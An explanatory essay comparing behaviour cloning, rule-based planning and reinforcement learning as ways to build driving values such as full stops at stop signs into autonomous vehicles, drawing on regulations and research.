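# Behaviour cloning, state-based modelling and reinforcement learning as ways to give autonomous vehicles driving values

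## What it means to give a car driving values

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or shuttle whose software does some or all of the driving. The usual scale, from the engineering society SAE, has five levels of automation. A level 2 car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself in certain conditions, but a person must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. A level 4 vehicle, such as a robotaxi, doesn't need a person ready to take over, but it works only within a limited area.

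A driving value is something the car's conduct should respect, such as safety, lawfulness, courtesy, or a fair spread of risk between the people in the car and the people around it. Some values are either met or not, like coming to a stop at a stop sign, while others are matters of degree, like how much room to leave a cyclist or how early to start braking.

Much of the public debate about these values has concerned the trolley problem, in which someone must choose who dies. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that none of the ethical problems autonomous vehicles will raise has this form, and that the objectives engineers choose for the system should be examined instead. The expert in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* also thinks it deeply flawed to have a car decide whose life is worth more, but he says the hard cases arise in exceptional situations, where the car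 can't meet its obligations to its passengers and to every other road user at once. Milder versions of that conflict come up on most trips. For example, giving a cyclist more room can mean crossing a lane line.

### From sensors to a trajectory

*Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (Gros et al., 2024) describes how driving software usually works. The software uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to model the car's surroundings, predicts how nearby objects will move, picks a path, and operates the steering, throttle and brakes to follow it. Engineers call these steps sensing, prediction, planning and control.

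For example, a car might be travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) towards a junction with a stop sign. The stop line is 25 metres ahead and a cyclist is coming from the right. Sensing detects the sign, the line and the cyclist. Prediction estimates that the cyclist will reach the junction in about four seconds. Planning selects braking to a halt at the line, and control sets the brake pressure.

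The state is the description used to make the decision: the car's speed, the distance to the line, the sign, and the cyclist's position and speed. An action is what the car does next, such as braking at 2 m/s². A policy is the rule or network that turns a state into an action. A trajectory is a sequence of positions and speeds over the next few seconds, and the planner is the part of the system that chooses it. For example, if the car brakes steadily at 2 m/s², it is 16 metres from the line after one second, 9 after two, 4 after three and 1 after four, and it stops at the line after five.

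If the car brakes at 1.98 m/s² instead, it crosses the line at 1 metre per second, slower than most people walk, and breaks the law. The passengers would barely feel the one per cent difference in braking force. A method that aims at roughly the right action can easily miss a driving value like this one.

### Three places to put a value

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce what recorded human drivers did. Each recording, or demonstration, supplies pairs of a state and the action the driver took in it, and training adjusts a neural network until its actions are close to the drivers'. No one writes a rule that the car should stop at stop signs. If the recorded drivers stop, the car should learn to stop, and if they roll through, it will probably learn that too. The car's driving values therefore come from the choice of demonstrations. Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser, in *When Engineering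 Meets Economics*, list where safety enters each method, and their entry for behaviour cloning is to show the system only safe human driving.

State-based modelling means planning from an explicit description of the situation, using rules, limits and costs that people have written. The term covers state machines and planners that search for a good path through a described scene. A state machine is a list of driving modes, which engineers also call states, with written conditions for moving between them. For example, the car switches from "stopping" to "waiting" only when its speed is zero, and leaves "waiting" only when the cyclist has gone by. A searching planner generates many candidate trajectories and rejects any that break a hard constraint, a condition that may not be broken whatever the gain. It then picks the remaining trajectory with the lowest total cost, where a cost is a penalty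 that other gains can outweigh. The driving value is written into the states and rules, so someone can point to the line that contains it.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, usually in simulation, to collect the most reward, a number that scores each step or outcome. Designers might give points for progress and take points away for a collision, for harsh braking, or for crossing a stop line without stopping. The size of each reward or penalty determines how much weight the policy gives to that value. Suppose rolling through a stop sign saves three seconds, each second is worth one point, and the penalty for rolling is two points. The best policy under that reward rolls through whenever the road is clear. Di and colleagues call a safety term in a reward a "soft" constraint because the car can still violate it if other considerations weigh more.

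Every method requires people to write something down. Gros and colleagues point out that even learned systems need "goal functions", which are explicit criteria for selecting training data, measuring errors and judging the finished car. The methods therefore differ mainly in where people write the value and how many steps separate it from the car's driving.

### Represent, enforce, inspect, change

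Anyone who puts a value into a car, or judges whether it is there, needs to know whether the method can represent the value and enforce it in each instance. In practice, it also matters whether people can inspect the value and change it without affecting the rest of the driving.

A method can represent a value if some choice of rules, demonstrations or rewards would make the desired driving the right answer. A full stop is easy to represent in code. Good judgement about braking is much harder, as Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, explained in the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). Braking late for an obstacle is uncomfortable, braking early is slow, and the best moment differs between low and high speeds. In his experience, engineers can't write such preferences in code, "at least not very well".

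His other example is a puddle on a two-way road. A written planner needs a cost for driving through the puddle and a high cost for entering the oncoming lane. Yet with a clear view and nothing coming, he says, the car should obviously go round. The example seems weaker than he suggests, because engineers could make the lane cost depend on visibility and traffic, and the written planner would then go round the puddle too. The real difficulty is that new cases keep arising, such as the chickens he shows crossing a road and the geese just standing in one, and somebody has to think of each.

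Written planners are also limited by how they represent the scene. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, favours explicit scene descriptions, but its paper *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) accepts that such a description may be too poor to reflect reality in full. If the description has no entry for puddles, no rule or cost function can take them into account.

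Enforcing a value is a stricter demand than representing it. A policy that stops at 999 out of 1,000 stop signs represents the value of stopping but does not enforce it. Di and colleagues note that a policy cloned from camera images sometimes brakes where people normally would not, because the recordings lack such scenes. A hard constraint enforces a value better because the planner discards every trajectory that breaks it. But the planner can only check trajectories against the state it receives, so it does not apply the stop sign rule if sensing misses the sign.

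Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz calculate how long it could take to reach a safety target with data alone. Suppose that a car fails once in a million hours and the target is once in ten million, and that the failures come from 1,000 different rare situations, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per hour of driving. A fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, then meets about one of these situations a day. Engineers must fix around 900 of them to reach the target, which takes about three years by this estimate, even if every fix works and breaks nothing else.

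On those assumptions, three years is too short. As the list of unfixed situations shrinks, the fleet meets them less often. When *k* situations remain, the expected wait for the next is 1,000/*k* days. The waits from *k* = 1,000 down to *k* = 101 add up to about 2,300 days, a little over six years. The 1,000 equally likely situations are invented. The two writers say nobody knows how the rare cases are distributed, and their company sells the engineered alternative. But the argument applies to any value that has to hold in situations the training data hardly covers.

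The clearest advantage of written designs is that they are easier to inspect. Di and colleagues observe that when a network goes straight from pixels to braking, its policy is not interpretable. Elluswamy himself says that Tesla's older approach, with explicit modules, was much easier to debug. But he adds that engineers can prompt the same network that drives the car for a 3D map of occupied space, the traffic lights and signs, or a plain-language reason for a decision. These outputs would help an engineer find out whether the network registered a stop sign. They are weaker evidence of how much the sign affected the decision, and the reason the network outputs for braking may not be what caused it to brake.

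In a state machine, it is easy to see how to change one value on its own. To make the car wait two seconds at a stop sign instead of one, an engineer edits a number, then checks whether anything else depended on it. In reinforcement learning, the edit to the reward is just as small, but the policy must be retrained, and its other behaviour may change. Behaviour cloning has no such number to edit, and Gros and colleagues warn that removing bad examples from the training set can disturb other learned behaviour, because the network has combined information from all the examples.

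Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz cite Elon Musk's account that Tesla had to remove rolling stops from its training data because human drivers tend to roll through stop signs. They conclude that hand-written code in such a system moves from the car into the software that prepares the data, where they think bugs may be harder to find. Choosing which clips to delete therefore sets a rule about stopping, and an inspector who looks only at the car will not find it.

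### The shift to end-to-end driving

In the late 1980s, the ALVINN project trained a neural network to steer a van using recordings of a human driver. But the companies that later set out to build driverless cars mostly divided the task among separate modules. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the industry used one module to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and another to detect when a light turned green. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project.

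An end-to-end system replaces that chain with one trained network that turns sensor data into a trajectory or control commands. Tesla made the switch for city streets with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which began to reach general users in January 2024. According to 42HOW's *End-to-End*, the release note described a single network replacing more than 300,000 lines of C++ code. In October 2025 Elluswamy said that the network had been driving Tesla's cars for the last few years, and that detecting vehicles and road edges was now only an auxiliary training task. Wayve, a British company, takes the same approach. In Auto Express' *Hello Wayve*, its president contrasts a single network with the older practice of describing the whole scene and then adding a separate layer to make decisions.

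Tesla says its move to end-to-end AI improves the car's values as well as its performance. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports a post in which Elluswamy wrote that self-driving cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems", and that a robot trained on what people do learns values "aligned with what humans value". This conflates what people do with what they value. Many drivers who roll through stop signs would still want a robotaxi to stop, and if Tesla removes rolling stops from its training data, it must also think that copying drivers isn't enough.

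Waymo now uses fewer, larger models, and *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that it can train them jointly from end to end. But the system also keeps an explicit description of objects, their attributes and the road layout alongside the learned signals that pass between components, and a separate onboard layer checks the trajectories that the network produces. The 2026 post from Waymo describes this layer as a "hard backstop" that tests plans against physical limits and traffic law. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software justified this design by saying that even the best models still hallucinate and a car on the road has no reload button. Waymo calls the checking layer AI-based and says that it incorporates techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it is more than a list of written rules. Waymo's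 post does not reveal how much of it people wrote by hand.

Waymo's account shows traces of all three methods. The company used to rely heavily on recordings of manual driving, but it now has far more driverless mileage. An automated evaluator called the Critic flags poor driving in the logs, and Waymo generates better alternatives as new training data. Waymo also uses reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards and penalties. The Critic must therefore supply a good part of the car's driving values, since it determines which driving needs correction.

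NVIDIA combines learned and classical driving software differently in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a level 2 car whose new driver-assistance software it expected on US roads by the end of 2026. One end-to-end stack (a stack is a full set of driving software) does the core driving, while a classical stack runs in parallel for redundancy and safety checks. NVIDIA describes the classical stack as safety-certified on its product page. NVIDIA's announcement doesn't explain how the system resolves disagreements between the two, such as when the learned stack would roll slowly over a stop line and the classical one would not.

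## Stating a value so that a method can use it

"Be considerate to cyclists" is a driving value, but it is too vague to use for training, programming or testing a car. A value specification states the value precisely enough for those uses. Ideally, two engineers who apply the specification to the same recording of a drive agree on whether the car followed it.

### Five kinds of specification

An absolute prohibition is a hard constraint on the state and action that must hold at every moment. For example, while a light is red, no action may carry the front of the car over the stop line. Whoever writes the constraint has to check that the car can always comply. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and is 5 metres from the line when the light turns red. Even braking hard, at 8 m/s², it needs 6.25 metres to stop, so it will break the rule whatever it does. The specification therefore also has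 to cover the amber phase, or make the car approach every light at a speed from which it can stop.

Ranked priorities put several rules in order. A car might rank not hitting anyone first, staying out of the oncoming lane second, and a smooth ride third. A planner compares two trajectories by the top rule and uses lower rules only to break ties. Strict ranking goes wrong if the top rule concerns collision risk, because two trajectories almost never carry exactly the same risk. A trajectory that is safer by one chance in a trillion then beats every quicker one, and the car may never leave its parking space. Ranked rules about risk therefore need a threshold below which a difference counts as a tie.

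A trade-off is a weighted sum of penalties, such as *w*₁ × delay + *w*₂ × risk + *w*₃ × discomfort. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, give the example of choosing a speed on a residential road lined with parked cars, where a child might run out. Driving down a 300-metre street takes 36 seconds at 30 km/h and 54 seconds at 20 km/h, a difference of 18 seconds. If the designers count one serious injury as equal to a billion seconds of delay (about 32 years), the car should drive at 30 km/h whenever the extra speed adds less than 18 chances in a billion of such an injury. The billion is invented, but the weights always imply some such number, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua want these trade-offs to be transparent so that society can influence them through regulation. Their company has an interest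 in saying so, but it's hard to see how a regulator could judge the trade-off without knowing roughly what the number is.

Some values are ways of driving that people recognise but struggle to put into words, such as edging into a line of merging traffic or slowing early enough for a pedestrian to see that the car will give way. The specification for such a value is a set of examples, as in behaviour cloning, and a measure of how closely the car's driving matches them. Someone still has to decide how close the match must be, because braking one per cent too gently can carry a car over a stop line.

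Finally, there are contested choices, where people's judgements conflict. Imagine a car behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road, with a queue building up. It can wait, squeeze past at low speed, or cross a solid line to pass with plenty of room. The specification consists of a record of what people prefer and a rule for combining their preferences. Majority voting may not work:

- Ana prefers waiting to passing wide, and passing wide to squeezing past.
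- Ben prefers passing wide to squeezing past, and squeezing past to waiting.
- Cem prefers squeezing past to waiting, and waiting to passing wide.

Two of the three prefer waiting to passing wide, two prefer passing wide to squeezing past, and two prefer squeezing past to waiting. Every option loses to another, so what the car does depends on which combining rule is chosen.

### The German rules of 2017

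Germany's transport ministry (BMVI) appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car industry managers and a bishop to write ethical rules for automated driving. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, 2017) contains 20 rules and includes all five kinds of specification.

Rule 9 absolutely prohibits the car from distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. Deleting these features from the state would stop the planner from using them, but it would also stop the car from taking extra care around children near a school. Since the rule covers only unavoidable accidents, an engineer has to decide how likely a collision must be before it counts as unavoidable, and how the car may use these features until then.

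Rule 7 ranks human life above animals and property. The commission had doubts about it, because damage to property could mean an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid, which might injure people. It adopted the rule anyway, judging it technically feasible and the option with the greatest potential to reduce accidents in most cases. That seems a reasonable way to choose a specification, but the rule has no threshold for risk, so an engineer can't tell from it whether a car should wreck a parked van to avoid a one in ten thousand chance of bruising someone.

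Rule 2 allows licensing only if automated driving promises less harm overall than human driving. This trade-off applies to the technology as a whole and doesn't set the weights for any single manoeuvre. A fleet could meet this condition while protecting cyclists slightly worse than human drivers do, if it protected its passengers very well. Under Rule 5, which partly fills this gap, driving should be defensive and anticipatory and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Taken literally, "as little risk as possible" would again mean keeping the car parked.

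The commission declined to specify the most contested choice, between one human life and another. Under rule 8, engineers can't standardise this decision or program it in a way that is ethically beyond question. Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission compares such programming to vaccination. If the programming lowers everyone's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who the victims will be. The members could not agree about cases where several people are already in immediate danger and the car can affect only how many of them die.

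An engineer needs to specify what the car should do in that case. Without a rule, it will still brake or steer, and objective functions or training meant for ordinary traffic will determine who gets hit.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

The British safety standard for automated vehicles refers to a kind of person and mostly specifies a manner of driving. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, headed *Statement of safety principles*, requires the transport secretary to write principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The courts use the same benchmark for human driving, according to the government's page *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

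The Department for Transport published ten draft principles on 17 June 2026 in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers. The department considers this higher than the standard of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. An earlier call for evidence had produced no clear definition of "careful and competent", only lists of behaviours such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules.

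The department also considered a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. British trials are too small to give statistically significant results, and collision figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete standard that defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This gives testers a human driver to compare the vehicle with, although two examiners might still mark the same overtaking manoeuvre differently.

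Principle 1 requires vehicles to follow traffic law and the Highway Code. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "legally" if it has an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction, so the principle is formally a limit on a probability rather than the absolute prohibition it resembles. Neither the Act nor the draft gives a figure for that limit. If a fleet passes 50,000 stop signs a day and fails to stop at one in 1,000, it commits 50 infractions a day, and someone has to decide whether that risk is acceptably low.

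Several other principles are about driving smoothly, predictably and considerately around pedestrians, cyclists, children, older adults and disabled people. To follow them, the car may need to notice some of the features that the German rule excludes in an unavoidable accident. A designer can satisfy both the principles and the rule by having the car use a person's age to decide how much room to leave but ignore it once a crash is certain. Removing age from the state altogether would satisfy only the German rule.

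Under Principle 6, the vehicle should seek to minimise risk to its occupants and other road users, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group. This combines a trade-off with a contested choice, and the draft has no formula for "disproportionate". The principle also restricts only increases in risk, so a fleet that halved the risk to car occupants and left the risk to cyclists unchanged would seem to comply.

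Responses to the consultation asked for different things. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne report their law firm's view that "seek to minimise" and "be considerate around" are too weak, and that vehicles should take active steps to minimise risk. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* asks on behalf of the technology industry for further guidance, but also for flexible application that judges behaviour in context. The guidance would help engineers more than stronger verbs would, because a duty to take active steps doesn't specify whether a vehicle should leave a cyclist 1.5 or 2 metres of space.

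The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). As of October 2026, the department still had to analyse the responses, and the statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it. Until it takes effect, the transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act.

### The dispute over trolley problems

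Brookings reports that Patrick Lin defends trolley problems as a way to isolate assumptions about unavoidable crashes, such as whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. This is a more modest aim than giving a definite answer for a definite situation, which these official texts also fail to do. He thinks programmers bear more responsibility than human drivers for a bad decision, because they have time to get it right while a driver has only a fraction of a second to react.

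Other defenders want data. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, describes the Moral Machine experiment, an online game that asked people around the world to choose between two outcomes of an unavoidable crash and collected nearly 40 million data points. Players generally spared humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. Its creators wanted to find out how society expects cars to divide the risk of harm. Three of them then joined a proposal to automate such decisions through a kind of vote that would aggregate people's opinions in the absence of agreed moral principles. In Germany, the resulting car would break rule 9, which forbids sparing people for being young.

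LaCroix objects that this misuses thought experiments. Philosophers vary a dilemma's details to find out which feature changes people's intuitions. Most people would pull a switch to divert a trolley from five people towards one, but many would not push someone onto the track for the same result. A philosopher then looks for a principle that explains the difference. The dilemma is designed to have no correct answer, so it can't be used to check whether an algorithm chooses correctly. An algorithm that scores well against the survey agrees with the average respondent, but it may not act ethically. LaCroix accepts, within limits, the reply that there are no moral facts and that social acceptability is therefore the best available measure. But he complains that researchers present the opinion data as ethics, and he worries that companies could one day call a car ethical because of its score.

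This is a good argument against treating the score as proof of ethical driving, but a weaker one against asking people for their views at all. A contested choice needs some record of what people think, as long as everyone calls it opinion.

In the Brookings paper, Heather Roff starts from how the software works. A car makes a long series of decisions based on probabilities, unlike the single decision with known outcomes in a trolley problem. To train a car on such dilemmas, engineers would have to simulate them hundreds or thousands of times and specify the right answer in advance, even though that answer is in dispute. Meanwhile, they have to settle ordinary conflicts between objectives, such as saving energy and keeping passengers comfortable, and the mathematics they choose favours some behaviour over others.

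Roff also argues that the problem disappears once someone picks a moral theory. A consequentialist saves the larger number, and someone who believes in strict rights considers killing impermissible whatever the numbers. That seems too quick, because the German commission ruled out trading one life for another and still couldn't agree on what to do when everyone was already in danger. Her point about everyday driving is much stronger. Moving 20 centimetres away from a cyclist and towards oncoming traffic shifts a little risk from one person to another, and a fleet does this thousands of times a day. Surveys about small risks like these would be more useful to an engineer than surveys about certain deaths.

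### A stop sign that most drivers roll through

A stop sign is a convenient test case for all three methods because in the United States the law is short and drivers widely ignore it. West Virginia Legislature's *West Virginia Code §17C-1-52* defines a required stop as "complete cessation from movement", and Kansas Legislature's *Uniform Act Regulating Traffic; Definitions* (2021) has the same wording. According to the law firm Shouse Law, a driver in California who rolls through a stop sign at 3 mph breaks the law even if there is no traffic.

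Engineers have to make several decisions before a car can follow even this simple rule. Speed sensors have errors, so "stopped" has to mean slower than some limit. If an engineer sets the limit at 1.5 metres per second, the illegal 3 mph roll (about 1.3 metres per second) counts as a stop. A limit of 0.1 metres per second is much safer.

The definitions of a stop in West Virginia and Kansas contain no minimum duration. A car that brakes to zero at 2 m/s² and immediately accelerates at the same rate has complied, but it spends only a tenth of a second below 0.1 metres per second. A recorder that logs speed ten times a second would take about one reading in that time, too few to distinguish the stop reliably from a slow roll. Requiring the car to stay still for a full second makes the stop easy to verify, but delays the passengers by a second at every sign.

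Where the car stops also matters. California's code, as Shouse Law quotes it, requires drivers to stop at the limit line, before the near crosswalk if there is no line, or at the entrance to the intersecting road if there is neither. A car that stops third in a queue must therefore stop again when it reaches the line.

A usable specification might then require the car to stay below 0.1 metres per second for at least one second before its front crosses the line, with its front no more than 2 metres behind the line. These numbers are illustrative. Two cars may cross the line at the same speed even if only one of them has stopped. A policy given only the present position and speed can't distinguish them, so the state must also record whether the car has already stopped.

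The exceptions are harder to list. Shouse Law's defences to a ticket include a hidden sign, a faded line and an emergency. An engineer has to write these as conditions in advance, whereas a court can weigh them afterwards. If the line has faded, the car can use the crosswalk or the edge of the junction instead. A hidden sign doesn't excuse a car whose map includes the sign. "Emergency" needs a list of cases, such as a police officer waving the car through or a lorry about to hit it from behind. In the lorry case, the specification has to rank avoiding a collision above stopping, so the prohibition becomes one of several ranked priorities.

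Drivers who roll through instead of stopping apply a different specification. They accept a risk that looks tiny on an empty road to save a few seconds, and recordings of them show illegal driving. Principle 10 of the British draft addresses this kind of conflict. It requires that human drivers whose data is used in a safety assessment should be unimpaired, undistracted and habitually follow traffic rules. It is unclear from the wording whether this also applies to recordings used for training. If it did, a developer teaching a car to stop might have to discard most of those recordings.

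## Behaviour cloning: learning values from recorded drivers

To clone human driving, a developer records drivers, selects clips to train on, decides how much each should count, trains a network and corrects its mistakes. A value such as stopping at stop signs can get lost at any of these stages.

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes how behaviour cloning was used in an early Waymo system. The team trained a network on about 26 million examples of expert driving, or some 60 days of driving. Each example showed the scene from above, with the lanes, stop signs, traffic lights, planned route and other road users drawn in, and the network had to output the car's path for the next two seconds. The team left out motorway driving because the picture covered only 64 metres ahead. They also left out long periods when the car stood still, some of which may have shown a driver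 waiting patiently for someone to cross.

### What the training rewards

Training adjusts the network to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, define it as the total mismatch between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. For a policy that outputs probabilities, the usual form is:

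loss = −Σ log π(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the state in demonstration *i*, *a*ᵢ is what the driver did, and π(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ) is the probability the policy gives to that action. Minimising the loss makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. The formula has no term for whether an action was legal, safe or considerate.

Suppose that in some state a share *f* of drivers stop fully and the rest roll through. If the policy gives a full stop the probability *q*, its average loss in that state is −*f* log *q* − (1 − *f*) log(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *q* = *f*. The clone with the lowest loss therefore stops fully as often as the drivers did. The car may stop less often if its software always picks the most probable action instead of drawing one at random. Bansal and colleagues' software picked the car's next position this way. If software choosing between stopping and rolling did the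 same, a policy that gave a full stop a 30 per cent chance would never make the car stop fully.

Networks that output a single speed have the same problem. Training on squared error pulls the output towards the average of the recorded speeds, and training on absolute error, which Codevilla and colleagues used, pulls it towards the median. If 0.5 per cent of drivers slow to zero at the line and the others slow to 1.3 metres per second, the average is 1.29 and the median is 1.3, both of which are illegal.

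### Making full stops count for more

Suppose a developer has 10,000 clips of drivers at stop signs, and 50 of them (*f* = 0.5 per cent) show a full stop. If the developer makes each of those 50 count *w* times as much as a rolling clip, the clone's probability of stopping becomes *wf* / (*wf* + 1 − *f*). For the clone to stop half the time, *w* must be 0.995 / 0.005 = 199. For it to stop 99 per cent of the time, *w* must be 99 times that, or about 19,700, and for 99.9 per cent it must be almost 199,000.

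Weighted by 19,700, those 50 clips supply 99 per cent of what the network learns about stop signs, so it also learns any peculiarities of the clips. Drivers who stop fully often do so because another car is coming. If another car was coming in 40 of the 50 clips, the network may learn to stop for cross traffic instead of for the sign.

The weight is also right only on average. At quiet junctions, perhaps one driver in 1,000 stops fully, and the same weight gives the car a 95 per cent chance of stopping there. If the software always takes the most probable action, a weight of 200 would be enough to make the car stop at a typical sign, but with that weight the car would roll through every quiet junction.

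Discarding the rolling clips, as Tesla did by Elon Musk's account, has the same effect on the loss as giving the remaining clips an infinite weight. Nothing in the training data then leads the network to give rolling any probability. But the developer also loses 9,950 recordings of people approaching a junction, looking out for pedestrians, choosing a gap and pulling away. If all 50 remaining clips come from dry roads in daylight, the network has no example of how to stop at a sign in snow.

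A less wasteful method would be to keep the clips of rolling stops but replace the few seconds around the stop line with a computed path that brakes to zero. The model would still learn the approach and the turn from these clips. An engineer would have to define what counts as a stop before editing them.

### How small errors add up

A clone can drive badly even if every demonstration is perfect, because its own mistakes take it into situations the recorded drivers never faced. The first model built by comma.ai, a driver-assistance company, had this problem. It predicted the steering angle from a camera image. In *Imitation Learning*, the company's founder, geohot, recalls that the car would hold its lane for maybe ten seconds and then drift to one side, although such a model easily scores well on recordings held back from training. Each steering error changed the next image, and in practice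 the errors nearly always lean the same way. A drift of 3 centimetres a second would take 30 centimetres off a cyclist's 1.5 metres of room in ten seconds. The company first fixed this by adding a second network that estimated the car's position in the lane and corrected the steering, which brought an engineered concept, the lane, back into a system that was supposed to learn everything from drivers.

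*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse than the expert a clone can do on average. Suppose each step of a trip carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the clone picks the wrong action with probability ε at each step, measured on the situations the expert gets into. Over *T* steps, the clone's expected total penalty is at most the expert's plus *T*²ε. The extra term grows with the square of *T* because an early mistake can spoil every later step. The clone has *T* chances to make a mistake, and on average *T*/2 steps are left to spoil, which gives an expected extra penalty of about *T*²ε/2.

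For example, a car that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 in a minute. With an error rate of one in 1,000, the bound allows 360 bad steps out of 600. If errors didn't spread, the expected number would be 0.6.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The expert drives first, and the developer trains a policy on the recording. Then the policy drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The developer adds these labelled situations to the data, retrains the policy on all of it and repeats the cycle.

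With enough rounds, the bound on extra bad steps falls to roughly *uT*ε, where ε is the error rate on the situations the policies themselves get into, and *u* is the most bad steps that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. An expert can bring a drifting car back to the middle of its lane within a few steps, so *u* is small for lane position. If *u* is 3, the example gives 1.8 bad steps instead of 360. But if a crash, which the expert can't undo, ruins the rest of the trip, *u* is close to *T* and the new bound is no better than the old one.

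Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space. Training the plain clone on more of the human expert's laps did not make it fall off less often, because the laps were nearly alike and didn't show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each.

DAgger corrects drift but not the expert's bad habits. Both bounds are relative to the expert's performance, so if the expert rolls through stop signs, the corrected clone will too. DAgger is also dangerous on public roads, because a half-trained policy has to get the car into trouble before anyone can label the right response.

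Bansal and colleagues instead created artificial examples of a car off course by altering recorded paths. They moved the car by up to half a metre and turned it by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth path back. They gave each altered example a tenth of the weight of a real one so that the network would not learn to swerve. In 20 simulated tests that began with the car off-centre before a bend, the final version of the network always recovered, while the plain clone never did.

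### Copying the wrong cue

A clone can match the recordings for the wrong reason, a problem called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network trained on images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

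A record of the car's own recent motion can mislead a network in the same way. The previous action is such a good guide to the next one that the network repeats it, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. Bansal and colleagues warn that such a network may learn to stop at a stop sign only if it is already slowing down, in which case it would never start to slow down and so never stop.

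They dealt with this by hiding the past motion in half of the training examples, which forced the network to find other cues. They then ran 20 simulated scenarios both with and without the stop sign, and the car behaved correctly every time. This is a good way to test for a value, because only the sign changed. But the sample was small, and a car that fails 14 per cent of the time would still pass 20 tests in a row about one time in 20.

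Checking a clone against held-back recordings does not reveal the problem. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an experiment in the video game GTA V, where one network received the car's past positions and another did not. The network with past positions predicted human driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of surprise, where lower is better) of 0.83 against 0.99. But when the networks drove, it needed more interventions (2.9 on average against 1.3) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the collision counts varied a lot. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues describe the same pattern of low error on recordings and poor driving in use in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023). Their remedy varies the starting conditions to work out which inputs to hide from the network, but they applied it to two simple control tasks, not to cars.

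Codevilla and colleagues found a form of causal confusion that makes cars wait too long. If a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and the recorder takes ten readings a second, the clip contains about 300 examples of staying put and one of moving off. A network can score well by staying put whenever its speed is zero. In simulation, cars driven by such networks stopped too much and had difficulty restarting. Giving extra weight to clips of full stops could make this worse, because the car stands still for longer in them.

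Researchers are still looking for remedies. *GABRIL* (2025) guides the network towards the relevant parts of the image using data on where people look. That could help a network notice a stop sign, but it could still learn to roll through the sign from drivers who look at it and do so.

### Emergencies that nobody recorded

Good drivers rarely crash, so their recordings contain little about how to avoid a crash at the last moment. Bansal and colleagues had no real collisions in their data and expected that a pure clone would not learn to avoid them reliably. They added penalties to the loss for overlapping with another road user or leaving the road. The altered paths sometimes made these errors, so the model could learn from the penalties. For a random half of the examples, they trained on the penalties without the imitation loss.

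They then tested five versions of the network on 20 simulated approaches to a parked car. The final version hit the car in 10 per cent of the runs, some of which began too fast to swerve in time. The other four hit it about half the time. The improvement is large, but it came from penalties that engineers wrote. The final version also sometimes grazed the edge of the road when it came up fast behind a slow car and tried to pass too aggressively.

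Codevilla and colleagues ruled out bad human habits as a cause of failure by using a computer driver as the demonstrator. It had full knowledge of the simulated town and always obeyed the traffic rules. None of the learned policies they tested could handle dense traffic reliably. Beyond a certain point, more recordings helped little or made driving in an unfamiliar town worse, which they attribute to the amount of routine driving growing faster than the variety of situations recorded.

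They also found that networks trained on the same data could drive quite differently, depending on the random initial weights and the order of the examples. A car could therefore lose a driving value between two software releases even if the training data stayed the same, so an inspector has to test each trained network rather than rely on checking the recordings.

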